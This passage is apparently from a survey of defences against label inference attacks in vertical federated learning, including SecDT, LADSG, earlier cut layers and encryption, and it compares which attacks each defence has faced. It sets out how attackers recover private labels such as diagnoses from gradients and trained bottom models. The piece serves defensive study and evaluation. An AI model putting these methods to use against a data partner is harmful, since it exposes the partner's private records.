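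SecDT also rescales every gradient row to the average length in its batch and adds noise to the labels. The rescaling gives the buyers much less influence on the feature party's weights than they should have. For example, in a batch with four buyers' rows of length 0.95 and 60 other rows of length 0.05, every row is rescaled to 0.106, which makes the buyers' rows about nine times shorter and the others about twice as long. This didn't noticeably harm the joint model in the experiments.

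With the whole defence in place, the norm attack had an AUC of 0.52 on Criteo, the direction attack 0.56, the spectral attack 0.55 and model completion 0.63. The joint model's AUC was about 0.77. Training took about 11% longer. Eight fake classes were enough against the first three attacks, but model completion didn't weaken until there were 20.

According to the abstract, the defence cut the AUC of the four attacks on Avazu by about 0.45. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's tables, where the attacks still average an AUC of about 0.57 with the defence. A drop of 0.45 would mean they averaged above 1 without it, which is impossible.

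The image results are also less reassuring than they look. Model completion got only 17% of the labels right on MNIST, while the joint model got 98%. But an attacker could ignore the joint training and sort its own images into groups. In the tests of the label enumeration attack, clustering alone put 88.7% of MNIST images in the right group, even though the attacker had only part of each image. Since the data is this easy to group, the 17% probably reflects a weak version of model completion.

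Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that knows about the defence and tries to find the number of fake classes. It groups the gradient rows into two clusters, then three, and so on, and picks the number that gives the clearest clusters. The attacker usually found the right number when the defence left out label noise, but rarely did when the noise was included.

An attacker could also work out which fake classes belong to the same diagnosis. Early in training, the model gives every fake class a probability of 1/8, so two records with different fake labels have residuals with a cosine of −0.14, whether or not they share a diagnosis. A trained model can separate cancer patients from healthy ones but can't predict which of the four "cancer" labels a patient drew at random, so it gives each of them a probability of about 0.25. Two cancer patients with different fake labels then have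 residuals with a cosine of −0.33, while a cancer patient and a healthy patient have a cosine of 0. If the top model roughly preserves these angles, the eight clusters fall into two groups of four. The attacker could then identify the cancer group from one known patient, or from knowing which diagnosis is rarer. The label noise would make this pattern less clear, but nobody has tested by how much.

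A simpler variant of this defence keeps the number of classes and secretly renames them. This doesn't hurt the model's performance, and Jiang, Fu and colleagues found that it can make their label enumeration attack no better than guessing. But the attack can still group records by class, so with two classes, a single known record is enough to undo the renaming. The renaming also failed on the credit data, where one class is about ten times as common as the other.

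### Softened labels and substitute gradients

*LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines three defences. The first trains the joint model on softened labels from a teacher, a second model that the label party runs itself. For each record, the label party keeps the teacher's k most likely classes, gives the top one a weight of 1 − ε and divides the rest equally among the others. With k = 3 and ε = 0.2, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This ε is unrelated to the ε in differential privacy. Yan and colleagues call this step anonymisation, but the top class still stands out, and once the teacher is accurate, that class is usually the true one.

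The second defence replaces each gradient with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution that matches earlier gradients. The label party keeps drawing until a candidate passes a similarity test, then puts the new numbers in the same order as the real ones. The reordering appears to give the label away when there is no top model. For example, if the real gradient is the earlier (0.665, −0.755, 0.090), where the negative entry marks the second class, and the label party draws 0.31, −0.12 and 0.48, reordering them gives (0.48, −0.12, 0.31). The lowest number is still in the second position. If the substitute numbers were all positive, an attacker that looks for a negative sign would fail, but one that chooses the lowest entry in each row would still succeed.

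The third defence discards uploaded gradients longer than a fixed limit, to catch active attackers. But in ordinary vertical training the feature party uploads embeddings, not gradients, so it isn't clear what the label party would measure.

Yan and colleagues report that LADSG cut the success of Fu and colleagues' three attacks by 30% to 60% on six datasets while reducing accuracy by less than 5%. On CIFAR-10 the attack's success rate fell to 0.270 with the full defence, 0.290 with the substitute gradients alone and 0.325 with the softened labels alone, so most of the benefit came from the substitute gradients. These are good results against the published attacks, but 0.270 is still well above the 0.1 expected from guessing, and the paper doesn't test an attacker that knows how the defence works.

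### Moving the cut layer earlier

The label party can also run more of the network itself and leave the feature party with a smaller bottom model. Liu, Xu and colleagues kept the total number of layers the same and moved the cut from two to five layers before the end. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both attacks on the trained bottom model.

| Dataset | Guessing | Clustering, late cut | Clustering, early cut | Completion, late cut | Completion, early cut |
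|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 94.7 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 44.3 | 13.8 | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 73.0 | 20.5 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.3 | 55.5 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 64.7 |

The joint model's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points and usually rose slightly. Moving the cut by one layer often weakened clustering a lot. On SVHN, clustering fell from 73.0% to 40.6%, while model completion fell only from 83.9% to 81.0%.

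In experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, moving the cut by three layers reduced clustering to near random guessing only on CINIC-10 and perhaps CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Model completion stayed far above guessing on every dataset, so the results do not fully support their claim that the change reduces the attacks to the level of random guessing. When the images are as simple as handwritten digits, the attacker needs only a few known labels to retrain the missing layers.

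They also tested the early cut together with five other defences: noise, limits on gradient length, compression and two methods that replace the labels with misleading ones. Adding the early cut improved all five. The benefit held for networks of different widths and for networks with 10 to 18 layers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues call the method free of overhead because the network keeps the same number of layers, but the label party has to run more of them. The feature party also loses some privacy, because with fewer layers on its side, its embeddings contain more of the original data. In the extreme case, it would send the scans themselves to the label party, which joint training was supposed to avoid. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise.

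A label party that moves the cut still needs a separate defence for the gradients it sends. In Li and colleagues' tests, gradients leaked the labels even at the feature party's first layer.

Other researchers protect the bottom model without moving the cut. Liu, Lou and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and colleagues that adds a loss term to stop the embeddings from forming groups. *VMask* (2025) proposes masking layers of the model to defend against model completion, after finding that some layers contribute more than others to label inference. It also aims to let the label party choose how much privacy it gets, which, according to the paper, existing defences against model completion don't do well.

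### Encryption and secure computation

Cryptography can hide messages without making them less accurate. Besides homomorphic encryption, the parties can use secret sharing, which splits each number into random parts. The two hospitals could split a residual of −0.4 into 5.1 and −5.5 and each hold one part. If they choose the parts properly, neither part alone contains any information about the residual. Each hospital can add shared numbers by itself, but multiplying two shared numbers requires the hospitals to exchange more messages, and a neural network needs millions of multiplications.

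Encryption adds a lot of communication and computation. Paillier encryption, a common choice for vertical training, turns a 32-bit number into 4,096 bits with a standard key. If each embedding has 128 numbers, the embeddings for a batch of 64 patients grow from 32 kilobytes to 4 megabytes. One pass over 45 million advertising records would send about 2.9 terabytes instead of 23 gigabytes. Packing several numbers into each encrypted message reduces this. *VMask* cites heavy computation as one reason cryptographic defences against model completion are impractical.

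Encrypting the messages stops the attacks that need a separate gradient for each record. The feature party still gets the gradient total for each batch and its own trained bottom model, and attacks that use either one still work.

In logistic regression, the label party can make batches larger than the number of its partner's features, so that the partner can't solve for each residual. This adds almost no burden, but an active attacker can get around it by inventing more features. Encryption makes these harder to notice because the label party can't inspect its partner's calculations. Adding noise to the totals before decrypting them would protect the labels better but reduce accuracy somewhat.

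Jiang, Fu and colleagues list nine label inference attacks and mark six as still working when a protocol protects the intermediate results and reveals only batch gradients. Five may be a better count, because the published tests of ExPLoit, one of the six, used a gradient for each record.

To block both routes, the parties must keep the bottom model encrypted or secret-shared after training as well. Neither party then has a usable copy, so every prediction for a new patient requires another secure calculation. The label party should also keep the predictions to itself, because a feature party that collects them can train a model to imitate them.

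### Which attacks each defence has faced

"Untested" means that none of these papers gives a result for that pair. The entries for encryption follow from what it hides, not from experiments.

| Defence | Sign attack | Norm and direction attacks | Clustering and spectral attacks | Model completion | Label enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | Weaker | Direction attack survives | Weaker | Survives unless the model suffers badly | Survives |
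| Compression | Survives | Untested | Weaker | Survives unless the model suffers badly | Mostly survives |
| Rounding | Survives | Untested | Untested | Survives unless the model suffers badly | Untested |
| Marvell | Untested | Close to guessing | Spectral attack survives | Works better than against SecDT | Untested |
| Randomised labels | Untested | Untested | Spectral attack survives | Untested | Untested |
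| SecDT | Untested | Close to guessing | Spectral attack close to guessing | Weaker | Untested |
| Secretly renamed classes | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails without known labels or unequal classes |
| LADSG | Weaker | Untested | Untested | Weaker | Untested |
| Earlier cut | Untested | Untested | Much weaker on most data | Weaker, but well above guessing | Untested |
| Encrypted messages | Blocked | Blocked | Survive | Survives | Survives |
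| Encrypted training and models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Few of these tests used an attacker that adapts to the defence. Jiang, Wang and colleagues tried to guess the number of fake classes in their own defence, and Jiang, Fu and colleagues gave the attacker known labels to undo their renaming. Li and colleagues designed Marvell against the best possible scoring of a single gradient, but they tested it only with the two attacks they already had, not with one that combines gradients from different passes. A label party could test a combined attack on its own records before the project starts, since it can play both roles and already knows the true labels.
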